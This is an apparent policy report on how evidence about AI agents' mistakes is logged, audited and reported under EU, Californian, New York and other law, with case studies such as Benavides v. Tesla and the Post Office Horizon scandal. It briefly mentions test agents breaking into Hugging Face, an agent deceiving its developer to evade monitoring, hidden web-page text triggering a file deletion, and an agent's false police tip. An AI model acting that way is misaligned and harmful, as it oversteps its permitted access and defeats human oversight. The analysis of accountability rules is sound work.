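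No auditor will satisfy everyone, which is an argument for having several. The AI Evaluator Forum letter asks companies to admit organisations with different views and to let them publish their disagreements. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. Having someone other than the company choose the auditors would be better still. A regulator with a legal right of access does not need the company's permission.

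The letter rules out any reward that depends on the findings, as well as other significant business between the auditor and the company. METR is funded by donations, and by August 2026 it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so losing the goodwill of any one developer would not threaten its funding. An auditor of small retail software firms is unlikely to find such donors. The shops that use these firms' software could have their trade association choose the auditor, and each firm could pay a fixed fee into a common fund before the audit begins.

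The weakest point in both arrangements is that the company can dismiss the auditor. Gyges objects that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it. A promise not to veto reports does little good if the company can end the auditor's access before she writes one. The letter asks for protection against retaliation, including lawsuits, and for funding that continues after unflattering findings. A contract could go further by fixing the auditor's term and requiring the company to announce it if it ends her access early, although the company could still do so.

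The letter would also allow redactions only for a fixed period and only to protect a few interests, such as privacy and security, and would let evaluators contact the company's board directly. METR has disagreed with Anthropic in public even though it depends on companies for access. In its November review, METR accepted Anthropic's view that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

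Publishing an auditor's verdict is still a poor substitute for publishing the evidence. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, written a month after her work at OpenAI, Cotra (2026) warns that it is premature to talk of "auditing" the risk of losing control of AI. Companies do not make standardised claims about that risk that anyone could cleanly verify, and there are no settled methods for measuring it, so the public would be relying on the private judgement of a few experts. This objection is much weaker for the narrower claims in an agent's log. An auditor can test whether the log includes every order from November, and can publish her method, sample size and number of mismatches without naming any customer. She could also publish the outcome of each complaint under its reference number, so that the retired man could look up his.

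## What the law requires developers and operators to record and report

An outside auditor such as METR sees only what a company agrees to show it. A public authority can sometimes demand more, but only if a law covers the agent, and as of December 2026 few agents are covered. Neither the EU AI Act nor California's SB 53 requires anyone to log what the shop's purchasing agent does or to report its mistaken orders for jars. The EU has also postponed the duties that would affect most operators, so a designer needs to know when each duty takes effect as well as what it requires.

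### Which agents the EU AI Act covers, and from when

The EU's 2024 AI Act has no separate category for agents. The European Commission regards a typical agent as an AI system built on a general-purpose model, so the rules for both apply. Most of the duties for systems apply to "high-risk" ones. Some are safety components of regulated products listed in Annex I, such as medical devices. The rest are used in eight sensitive areas listed in Annex III, including employment and law enforcement. When the Commission prepared the Act, it estimated that 85% of AI systems would face no requirements.

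Whether an agent is high-risk depends on its purpose. If the shop were in Dublin, its purchasing agent would not be high-risk, but an agent that ranked its job applicants would be, even if both ran on the same model. The Commission is still working out the details in its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), under which a company could not avoid the rules by splitting a high-risk task among several agents.

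Under the Act, a "provider" is a company that puts a system on the market under its own name, and a "deployer" is one that uses the system in its work. If the software firm rents out the recruitment agent under its own brand, the firm is probably the provider and the shop the deployer, even though the firm runs the agent. The company that made the underlying model has separate duties.

The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. A week before that date, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to the products in Annex I.

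Systems already on the market by then remain exempt until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A firm that launches a recruitment agent in November 2027 could therefore run it for years without the logging duties, as long as it doesn't change the design significantly. Most firms update their agents often, so how long the exemption lasts will depend on which updates count as significant.

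### What a high-risk agent must log

The European Commission's text of *Article 12* requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The log must cover events that help to identify risks, monitor the system after its release and check how it is operating. The article sets minimum log contents, such as the start and end of each use, only for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. The provider of a recruitment agent therefore has to decide which events are relevant. An auditor could test that log for completeness only after agreeing with the provider on what it should contain.

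Article 12 of the EU AI Act does not require logs to show whether they have been altered. It mentions no hashes, signatures or outside witnesses, so a file that the provider can edit at will would satisfy its wording. The Act's cybersecurity rule, Article 15, covers attacks by unauthorised third parties, so it does little to stop a provider from rewriting its own log. Future technical standards may require more. Until they do, an operator that wants outsiders to trust its log has to add protection against tampering voluntarily.

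Providers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, according to *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the provision. The European Commission's text of *Article 26* puts the same duty on deployers. Other laws, especially on data protection, can change the period. Both articles cover only logs "under their control", so a deployer has no logs to keep if the provider stores them all. The deployer's contract with the provider should give it a copy.

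The period must be at least six months and must suit the system's purpose, but many companies will probably use the minimum. Six months would be too short for problems that take as long to find as Anthropic's January 2026 incident, which the company discovered about seven months later.

### Who can demand the logs

A provider must give an authority access to a high-risk system's logs when the authority makes a reasoned request (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 21 Cooperation with Competent Authorities*). This duty has also been postponed (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 21*). Article 21 sets no deadline for the provider's answer, and it gives rights only to authorities, so a rejected applicant or an equality campaigner cannot use it. Public bodies that protect fundamental rights can ask the supervising authority for documents, and that authority can obtain them from the provider or deployer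 if necessary.

Which authority supervises an agent depends mainly on who made its model. If one company develops both the model and the agent, as Anthropic does with Claude Code, the AI Office, a part of the European Commission, usually supervises the agent. If a company builds its agent on another company's model, a national authority supervises it.

The Digital Omnibus gave the AI Office powers to investigate the agents it supervises. The Office's officials can enter business premises, copy records and question staff. They can order a company to explain its system and keep any data needed to check compliance, and they can bring in independent auditors whom the company does not choose and cannot dismiss. A company that ignores a binding request faces penalties of up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day of delay. For a company with an annual turnover of €7.3 billion, that is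 up to €1 million a day.

These powers are much stronger than anything METR has, but they can be used only to enforce the Act. Until December 2027, most agents are subject mainly to bans on a few practices and rules on telling people that they are dealing with AI. An order to retain data also comes too late for anything the company has already deleted or altered.

### Reporting a serious incident

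A log is of little use to an authority that has no reason to ask for it. Article 73 therefore requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents. The Act defines these as incidents or malfunctions that directly or indirectly lead to one of four kinds of harm:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
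- serious harm to property or the environment

The European Commission's text of *Article 73* requires the provider to report an incident as soon as it establishes that the system caused it, or probably did. The deadline is 15 days after the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident. It is 10 days for a death and two days for disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement. The provider can send an incomplete report first and the details later.

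Suppose the software firm launches its recruitment agent in January 2028. On 1 March the Dublin shop notices that the agent has rejected every applicant over 50, which may break EU law on age discrimination. The shop must immediately tell the software firm and then the Irish authority. If the firm's 15-day deadline runs from the day the shop noticed, the firm must report by 16 March. A shop that waited until 11 March to tell the firm would then leave it only five days, which is a good reason for firms to require immediate notice in their contracts.

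The authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving the report, and it must also inform the public bodies that protect fundamental rights. The firm has to investigate, but it must tell the authority before changing the agent in a way that could affect later findings about the cause. This is the closest the Act comes to protecting evidence from the company under investigation, but the rule covers the agent and does not mention the log.

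artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives 2 August 2026 as the date on which the reporting duty began. But the duty covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define those do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest, so probably nobody owes a report under Article 73 before then.

### The duties already in force for the largest models

Since August 2025, Article 55 of the EU AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk" to "keep track of, document, and report" serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay (quoted by Mishcon de Reya). The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations poses systemic risk. A model's autonomy and its use of tools can also bring it into this category.

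The voluntary code of practice that accompanies Article 55 sets reporting deadlines in days, which the article itself does not. Developers that sign the code, as OpenAI and Anthropic have, promise to submit a first report within two days of learning that their model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. They have five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm.

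The AI Office has been able to enforce Article 55 since 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission, the office can demand information, test a model, have it withdrawn from the market and fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. The office still regards informal talks with developers as its "first tool of choice".

The incidents of summer 2026 showed how uncertain the duty to report incidents under the EU AI Act is. OpenAI had filed a serious-incident report by early September, but Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, says the Act may not have required one. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that OpenAI did have to report the break-in at Hugging Face, but that future incidents may fall outside the Act.

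The Act's wording allows both views. The four kinds of harm it lists do not include unauthorised access to a computer, so a lawyer has to argue that a break-in seriously harmed property or breached fundamental rights, for instance by exposing personal data. The definition also refers to AI systems, whereas Article 55 regulates models. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were still being tested, so a company could also argue that they were not yet on the EU market.

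In October Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's head of technology policy, said that the AI Office had begun enforcing the rules and had sent requests for information about security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report that the requests went to OpenAI and Anthropic after the office found the documents they had volunteered insufficient. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents. Either way, the office did not have to rely on the documents the companies chose to share, which is an advantage a regulator has over an invited auditor.

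### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the EU's figure. It has stricter duties for those with annual revenue above $500 million. An operator that only uses such a model has no duties under it. The developer must report a "critical safety incident", which the law defines as one of the following:

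- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's files without permission, and a person dies or is injured as a result
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or is injured
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk

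A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A developer therefore has to report an agent that breaks into another company's server without injuring anyone only if the agent also deceived the developer and made a catastrophe materially more likely. The EU's definition is broader but still has gaps.

The developer must send the report to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering the incident. An analysis for the California Legislature describes the deadline as 15 days from the incident itself, but under the law a developer that discovers an incident seven months later still has 15 days to report it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

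The report can be very short. Under the text of the law reproduced by Counsel Stack, it must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. The developer does not have to attach a log or transcript, and SB 53 does not require it to keep any. The office therefore receives the developer's account of the evidence and has little to check it against. Members of the public can also file reports, which would be a useful check if they could find out that a frontier model was involved.

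California exempts the reports from its public records law, but the office may share them with the governor, the legislature and the federal government. It must also publish an anonymised summary each year. The first is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. Because so few companies train models this large, the summary will have to be vague to keep them anonymous.

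New York's RAISE Act follows California's law in most respects but gives large developers only 72 hours to report an incident after determining that it occurred. Reports go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which is to publish an annual report. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, and it is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

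The federal government has tried to override laws like these. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In the same order, he told the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national reporting standard that would replace conflicting state rules. Congress can override a state law and a court can strike one down, but an executive order cannot repeal one. Developers should check whether Congress or a court has acted before they stop filing in California or skip New York's first deadlines.

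### Guidance in Singapore and access for researchers in Europe

In January 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a voluntary model governance framework for AI agents. It advises organisations to limit an agent's access before deployment, make named people responsible for it, monitor it in use and tell users what it can do. It also recommends giving each agent an identity that links it to a person or organisation. Because the framework applies to any agent, however low the stakes, it suits the operator of a purchasing agent better than most of the AI Act does.

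The companion report to the Singapore Consensus, from Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), includes traceable identity and auditability among ten principles for managing agents. It also concludes that no single actor can make agents safe, because responsibility is spread across developers, deployers, cloud companies and open-source projects. A voluntary framework can address all of them, but it does not help a shop whose software supplier ignores it. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that companies need stronger incentives to use existing methods, which they write could have prevented many recent AI incidents.

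Europe already has a law that gives outsiders access to company records, although it was written for social media and search engines. Article 40 of the Digital Services Act covers platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. It works as follows:

1. A researcher applies to a national regulator with a plan to study a systemic risk, such as the spread of illegal content.
2. The regulator checks that she belongs to a research organisation, is independent of commercial interests, has disclosed her funding and can keep the data secure.
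3. If she qualifies, the regulator orders the platform to give her access by a set date.
4. The platform has 15 days to object that it lacks the data, or that access would endanger security or trade secrets. It must then propose an alternative, and the regulator decides.
5. The researcher publishes her results free of charge.

A similar rule for agents could let a researcher study 100,000 traces, with names removed, to find out how often agents give strangers' phone numbers to websites. Neither the AI Act nor SB 53 includes such a rule. Article 40 would also solve the main problem with METR's arrangements, since the company neither selects the researcher nor decides whether she may continue. But it is meant for studying risks to society, and a researcher could not use it to resolve the retired man's complaint.

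### Where the evidence goes

| Rule | Who keeps the record? | Who may demand or receive it? | On what trigger? | How fast? | Does the public see it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU logs for high-risk systems (from December 2027 or August 2028) | Provider and deployer, each for the logs it controls | National authority or AI Office | A reasoned request | No fixed deadline | No |
| EU incident reports for high-risk systems (in practice, from the same dates) | Provider | National authority or AI Office | One of four kinds of serious harm | 2, 10 or 15 days | No |
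| EU incident reports for the most advanced models (in force) | Developer | AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate | A serious incident | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code | No |
| California's SB 53 (in force) | Developer, but with no duty to keep logs | Office of Emergency Services | A critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Only an anonymised yearly summary |
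| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Large developer | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Similar to California's | 72 hours | Only a yearly report |
| Singapore's framework (voluntary) | Organisation that uses the agent | Nobody | None | None | No |
| Digital Services Act, Article 40 (in force, for platforms) | Very large platform or search engine | Regulator, for an approved researcher | An approved study of a systemic risk | By the date in the order | The results, but not the data |

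Under all the binding AI rules in the table, evidence goes to an authority rather than to the people an incident affects, whose own rights come mostly from other laws. The reporting duties also cover only severe harm, so a company may never have to report an agent that makes thousands of small mistakes, such as losing someone £50 or causing them an afternoon of unwanted calls. None of the laws requires a log that the company cannot alter without detection.

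### The case for confidential reports, and against it

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) lists early warning of harmful patterns as the first purpose of incident reporting. An authority that receives reports from many companies can see patterns that no single company can. If the same flaw in a popular model made 30 recruitment agents discriminate, each provider might mistake its own case for an isolated fault, but an authority with all 30 reports could see that the cases were related.

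Companies are likely to report incidents more fully if they do not expect their reports to be published or used in a lawsuit soon afterward. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains that the EU's reporting template for advanced models is meant to reassure companies by making clear that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. Publishing a report early could also expose victims' personal details or a weakness that nobody has fixed yet, which attackers could exploit.

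One objection to these reporting requirements is that outsiders cannot tell whether the reports lead to anything. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that the public may have no access to companies' incident reports in California and that the consequences of a report are unclear. It adds that SB 53 does not protect outside evaluators from retaliation if they report a danger. An authority may be short of staff or reluctant to embarrass a large employer, and if its files are closed, outsiders will not know which reports it ignored. Under the Digital Omnibus, the AI Office must publish its decisions on breaches and fines and name the company, but it does not have to publish incident reports that it does not pursue.

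Most of the reasons for secrecy apply only to particular details or to the first few weeks after an incident. For decades, pilots and air traffic controllers in the United States have sent confidential reports to a system run by NASA, which removes the names and publishes many of the reports in a searchable database. An AI authority could follow this example by publishing a short account of each incident once the company has fixed the fault. The account would give the type of agent, the harm, when the incident began, when the company discovered it, and whether the company has told the people affected. Anonymity would be harder to preserve than in aviation because there are few large developers. For serious incidents, the public interest in knowing what happened probably outweighs a developer's interest in staying anonymous.

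Authorities could also make the reports easier to verify without making them public. They could require a company to attach a checkpoint of its log to its first report. If an authority later demanded the log, it could compare the log with that checkpoint.

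## What the law lets affected people see

Filing a checkpoint with an authority does little to help the people an agent has harmed. They first need notice that an agent was involved, then an explanation of what it did. If the company won't remedy the harm, they also need evidence that will convince a court.

Suppose the shop, the supplier and the retired man are all in Dublin, and the shop and supplier are limited companies. The table shows which EU rights each could use regarding the order for 40 boxes and the calls about jars.

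| Right | The shop | The supplier | The retired man |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice of a data breach | No | No | No, because the risk to him is too low |
| Access to personal data (GDPR, Article 15) | No, but its manager can ask for data about herself | No | Yes, if he can find out whom to ask |
| Explanation of an automated decision (GDPR, Article 15) | No | No | No, because the agent decided nothing about him |
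| Explanation of a decision based on high-risk AI (AI Act, Article 86) | No | No | No |
| Disclosure under the Product Liability Directive | No | No | Only if the calls made him ill |

The two companies can still sue under ordinary contract law and see whatever documents the Irish courts allow. The retired man has the most useful right in the table, although he knows the least of the three.

### Notice when no data has leaked

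The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, requires an organisation to tell people about a breach of their personal data if the breach is likely to put their rights and freedoms at high risk. The organisation must do this without undue delay and explain in plain language what happened, what the consequences may be and whom to contact. All fifty American states also have breach notification laws. In California, companies must notify residents within 30 days of discovering that someone has obtained certain unencrypted data about them, such as Social Security numbers.

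These duties apply only when security fails, whatever other harm the agent does. The manager would probably get a notice if an intruder copied her bank details from the operator's log, but these duties don't require one when the agent orders 40 boxes instead of 4, because nobody broke in. An agent that sends the police a false tip, as one did in Philadelphia in 2026, may not have leaked anyone's data either. A lawyer could argue that the agent disclosed the retired man's number without authorisation, but a few calls about jars do not pose a high risk to his rights.

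The breach rules also work badly when an agent breaks into another company's system. That company must notify its customers, but it may not know about the break-in. The agent's developer may have the whole attack in its transcripts, but the rules do not require it to warn that company.

Another GDPR rule looks more promising for the retired man. An organisation that gets someone's personal data from a third party or a public source must normally tell that person within a month. But the agent mistook the number for the shop's own, so nobody at the shop or the operator knew they had a stranger's data.

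The AI Act requires agents that deal directly with people to make clear that they are AI. The rule might have alerted the glassmaker, if a contact form counts as dealing with him directly. It doesn't require the agent to name the company behind it, nor does it require anyone to report a mistake afterwards.

Users of the software have slightly better protection. Since 11 September 2026, makers of digital products have had to send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a severe security incident, according to The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026). The Cyber Resilience Act, which sets this deadline, also requires them to inform affected users. The shop might therefore hear about an attack on agent software it had bought, but this duty does not cover the retired man because he is not a user.

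An operator could go further than the law requires and promise to contact anyone whose details its agent has used wrongly, and any firm that has received a mistaken order, as soon as it discovers the error. This would usually take little effort, because the operator's log often already contains a phone number or email address.

### Following the phone number back

Once the retired man knows that something is wrong, Article 15 of the GDPR lets him ask an organisation for a copy of the data it holds about him, where the data came from and who has received it. He could proceed like this:

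1. He asks the glassmaker where he got the number. The glassmaker must pass on whatever he knows about the source, which is the contact form and any name on it.
2. If the form names the shop, the man sends the shop a request. The shop is probably the "controller", the party that decides why and how to use the data. The operator is then its "processor" and has to help it answer.
3. The shop searches the operator's log for the number and replies within a month, or within three months if the request is complex.

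The reply should identify the out-of-date web page and any other websites that received the number. In a 2023 case about the Austrian postal service, the Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, held that people can normally demand the names of the recipients, not just a description such as "retailers". In a case about a Finnish bank the same year, it held that a customer could learn from the bank's logs when and why staff had looked at his data, but usually not which employees had looked.

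An access request therefore gives the man much of what the sorted index of log entries would, without any cryptography and usually for free. But he has to trust that the shop's list is complete, and the request fails if the form named nobody. The shop's manager could use the same right to see the entry recording her approval, which might settle whether she approved 4 boxes or 40.

The supplier has no such right, because the GDPR protects living people, not companies. The regulation also doesn't cover people whose data the agent never used. Suppose the 40 boxes were the supplier's last, and a jam maker lost a week's work because she could not buy any. The agent harmed her, but its log contains nothing about her, so she has no data to request.

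### Explaining a decision without giving away the formula

Seeing their data may not tell people why a decision was made. Article 15 separately lets them obtain "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions, mainly those that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. A recruitment agent that rejects job applicants makes such decisions, but the purchasing agent made none.

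The leading case is the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her a poor credit risk. The agency told her that it had given certain facts about her equal weight, and sent her a score that suggested very good credit. It argued that trade secrecy protected the rest.

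An expert appointed by a Vienna court thought CK needed much more, including the formula, the value the agency had given her for each factor, and a list of other people's scores from the six months before and after hers. She could have used those scores to check whether the agency's explanation was true.

The CJEU confirmed that CK had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would satisfy this right, because most people could not understand them. The court suggested that the agency might tell her how much the result would have changed if her personal data had been different.

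The CJEU ruled that a company cannot simply refuse to give an explanation on grounds of secrecy. If the company believes that an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. An Austrian law generally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake, and the CJEU held that EU law does not allow such a blanket exclusion.

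For agents, this means a full trace is not enough, because it may run to hundreds of pages and the reasoning the model wrote down may not be what determined the result. Testing what would have changed the outcome is more useful. Suppose a recruitment agent rejects a 55-year-old. The firm could run the agent 100 times on her application and 100 times on a copy that gives her age as 35. If the agent rejects the first version 80 times and the second 20 times, her age evidently mattered. The firm can do this only if it has kept the application, the agent's instructions and access to the same model.

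CK's case also shows that the right can work so slowly that few people would pursue it over a €10 phone contract. An Austrian court ruled in her favour in October 2019, and she was still trying to enforce that decision when the CJEU ruled in February 2025, more than five years later.

### What Article 86 adds

According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* page, Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to have the deployer of an AI system explain the role the system played in a decision and the main elements of that decision. The right applies only when the decision rests on the output of a high-risk system in one of the sensitive areas listed in Annex III, apart from critical infrastructure. The decision must also have a legal or similarly significant effect that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

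Article 86's main advance on the GDPR is that it applies even when a human makes the final decision. An employer must still comply if a manager reads the recruitment agent's ranking and then rejects an applicant. This advance is limited by a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, in which the CJEU held that producing a score already counts as an automated decision under the GDPR if the lender draws strongly on it. Article 86 also applies only where no other EU law gives the same right. According to a commentary published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, Article 86 is likely to have limited practical effect for these reasons and because it covers only high-risk systems.

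Probably nobody can use Article 86 yet. The *Article 86* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives the original starting date of 2 August 2026, but the rules that define high-risk systems in Annex III now apply only from December 2027. Annex III does not list purchasing, so the article will not help the shop or the supplier even then.

### Evidence under the Product Liability Directive

A company's explanation may be self-serving, so an injured person usually needs the underlying records to win compensation. The *EU Product Liability Directive* (2024) makes those records easier to get and helps claimants who still cannot prove exactly what went wrong. It treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for harm from defects even if they were not careless.

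Suppose the shop's manager also lets the agent tidy the files on her own laptop, and it deletes ten years of family photographs. The software firm rents out the agent under its own brand, so it counts as the manufacturer. Normally she would have to prove that the agent was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it. Articles 9 and 10 help her in several ways:

1. She presents enough facts to make her claim plausible, such as a backup from the day before and the agent's message that it had "removed 4,000 unused files".
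2. The court orders the firm to disclose relevant evidence in its possession, such as the trace and similar complaints from other customers.
3. If the firm fails to disclose it, the court presumes that the agent was defective. It does the same if the agent obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use or broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm.
4. If the agent was defective and the damage is typical of that defect, the court presumes that the defect caused it.
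5. If the case is still too complex to prove after disclosure, she has to show only that a defect was likely, or that it was a likely cause.

The firm can try to rebut each presumption. The manager can show that the case is too complex without explaining how the AI works or why that makes her claim difficult. If hidden text on a web page triggered the deletion, the firm cannot avoid liability for an agent that was less safe than people were entitled to expect by blaming the attacker. It also cannot use its contract to exclude its liability to her.

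The disclosure order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets by restricting who sees a document or allowing redactions, as Mondaq's *Defective by Design* explains. Courts can also require evidence in an understandable form, which helps when the evidence is a million-token trace. Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues (2025), in *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules*, found that countries are interpreting this requirement differently. Denmark's draft law lets courts order a company to compile new documents from existing information, while Finland's lets them decide only how the company presents existing evidence.

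A company can disclose only the records it has kept. People can bring claims for up to ten years after a product goes on the market, or 25 years if an injury is slow to appear, but the AI Act requires logs from high-risk systems to be kept for only six months at minimum, and most agents have no minimum. Deleting logs early is still risky for a company because it may need them to rebut a presumption against it.

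Neither the shop nor the supplier can use these rules to claim for the jars, because only natural persons can claim, and the directive covers only injury, damage to private property and the loss of private data. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that the directive's strict liability does not extend to lost money, and gives the example of JPMorgan, which leaves customers to bear the losses their AI agents cause. The retired man is a natural person, but he would need a medically recognised psychological injury, and a few weeks of annoying calls will rarely cause one.

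### Four days before the deadline

EU countries must put the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and many will be late. In August, the law firm Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) listed three countries that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with draft laws, seven at an early stage and five with no visible progress. Germany has since finished too, publishing its law on 27 October. Austria's government had still not sent a bill to parliament by 4 December, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026).

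Ireland was among the seven countries at an early stage, so the Dublin manager may have to wait. Until a country passes a law implementing a directive, a claimant generally cannot enforce the directive against a private company, although judges must interpret existing law in line with it as far as they can.

The new rules also cover only products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. An agent released earlier stays under the old rules unless the firm later modifies it so much that it counts as a new product. Lawyers will probably argue about which updates go that far, as with the AI Act's exemption for existing systems.

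National laws may differ on the presumptions too. Reed Smith notes that Finland and Sweden have proposed a less demanding test than the directive's "excessive difficulties", which would make a presumption easier for claimants to obtain. The directive does not expressly allow this, so courts may have to decide whether it is permitted.

### The directive that the Commission withdrew

A second law would have filled some of the gaps for businesses. The European Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive in 2022 for claims based on fault, such as negligence, and withdrew it in 2025. Both companies and individuals could have used it, and they could have claimed for financial losses where national law allowed it. Before suing, they could have asked a court to order disclosure of evidence, and the court could also have ordered the company holding the evidence to preserve it.

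However, the disclosure rules covered only high-risk systems, so the supplier still could not have used them to obtain the purchasing agent's log. If the supplier had first proved that the operator was negligent, it might at most have benefited from a presumption that this negligence caused the agent's mistake. Bringing back the old text would therefore not be enough for most disputes between an agent's operator and the firms it deals with.

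The agent incidents of summer 2026 revived the debate. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called in October for a new liability law. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wants it to cover testing and development as well as finished products. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook, parts of which are not yet in force.

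Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, an AI policy non-profit, said that several members see gaps that leave European businesses exposed when AI companies' experiments go wrong (Jahangir, 2026, *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*). The members have the stronger case on access to evidence. The AI Act lets authorities fine a company and demand its logs, but if an agent damages a firm's server, the Act gives that firm no right to compensation or to the logs.

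### Discovery in American courts

In the United States, the supplier would have a better chance of seeing the log. Once a federal lawsuit is under way, each side can use a process called discovery to demand any relevant documents from the other, unless they are legally privileged or the request is out of proportion to the case. Companies can use discovery too, including in cases about financial losses, and a party can also subpoena an outsider, such as the developer of the agent's model.

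A company that can reasonably expect a lawsuit has to preserve relevant records. If it carelessly loses electronic records that can't be replaced, the judge can order measures to offset the disadvantage to the other side. But the judge can tell the jury to assume that the lost records were unfavourable to the company only after finding that it intended to deprive the other side of them. An operator that has no reason to expect a lawsuit and deletes all its logs after 30 days will usually face no penalty.

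Courts have ordered discovery of AI records on a large scale. In January 2026, a federal judge in New York upheld an order for OpenAI to give 20 million ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed, to news organisations suing it for copyright infringement. The people who wrote them were not parties to the case, so discovery, like telemetry, reduces the privacy of outsiders.

Discovery is far too expensive for a dispute over 40 boxes of jars, because a few hours of a lawyer's time would cost more than the order. The shop's contract with the operator may also require arbitration, which usually allows less discovery. Claimants also have to know what to ask for, and judges often let companies mark what they hand over as confidential, so one victim may win with documents that the next victim never sees.

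### The missing file in *Benavides v. Tesla*

In April 2019, a Tesla with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on ran through a T-junction in Key Largo, Florida, while its driver was reaching for his phone. It hit a parked car, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

Within minutes of the crash, the car sent a package of video and sensor data to Tesla's servers and deleted its own copy. The telemetry was designed to work this way, and it left the company with the only usable record. When the plaintiffs' lawyers asked for the data, Tesla said it could not find any. The plaintiffs then had specialists examine a computer chip from the wrecked car. They found traces of the upload, which showed that the file had reached Tesla, and the company located it on its servers. Tesla's lawyers called the earlier failure to find the data a mistake and denied hiding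 anything.

A federal jury in Miami found Tesla one-third responsible in August 2025, after hearing about the data and its disappearance. Tesla's share of the $129 million in compensation was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal. In February 2026, the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial.

Discovery worked in this case because the plaintiffs had the car. When an agent runs on an operator's server, the customer has no comparable physical evidence, so a customer who is told that the trace no longer exists may have no way to disprove it. A receipt or a membership proof sent to the customer at the time could serve the same purpose as the chip by showing that a particular record had existed, even if the customer had never read that record.

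### Horizon and the presumption that computers work

In 1999 the Post Office, which the British government owns, began installing Horizon, an accounting system run by Fujitsu, in its branches. Self-employed subpostmasters managed most of the branches, and the Post Office made them pay for any shortfall Horizon showed. Courts convicted more than 900 people of theft, false accounting and similar offences in cases involving Horizon evidence. The Post Office itself prosecuted about 700 of them.

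Fujitsu held the detailed transaction records and a log of known errors. A subpostmaster could print reports from the branch terminal but could not see those records or the log. The Post Office could request the detailed records but often prosecuted without doing so. English courts also presumed that a computer had been working properly unless someone produced evidence that it had not, and Fujitsu held most of that evidence.

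The records came out through a civil case that 555 claimants brought against the Post Office. The Post Office resisted disclosing the error log but eventually had to hand over thousands of entries. A former Fujitsu engineer testified that staff could change branch accounts remotely. In December 2019 the High Court found that bugs had caused shortfalls in branch accounts, and that Fujitsu could insert transactions without the subpostmaster's knowledge. Fujitsu, whose software was in question, could therefore alter the records used to convict people.

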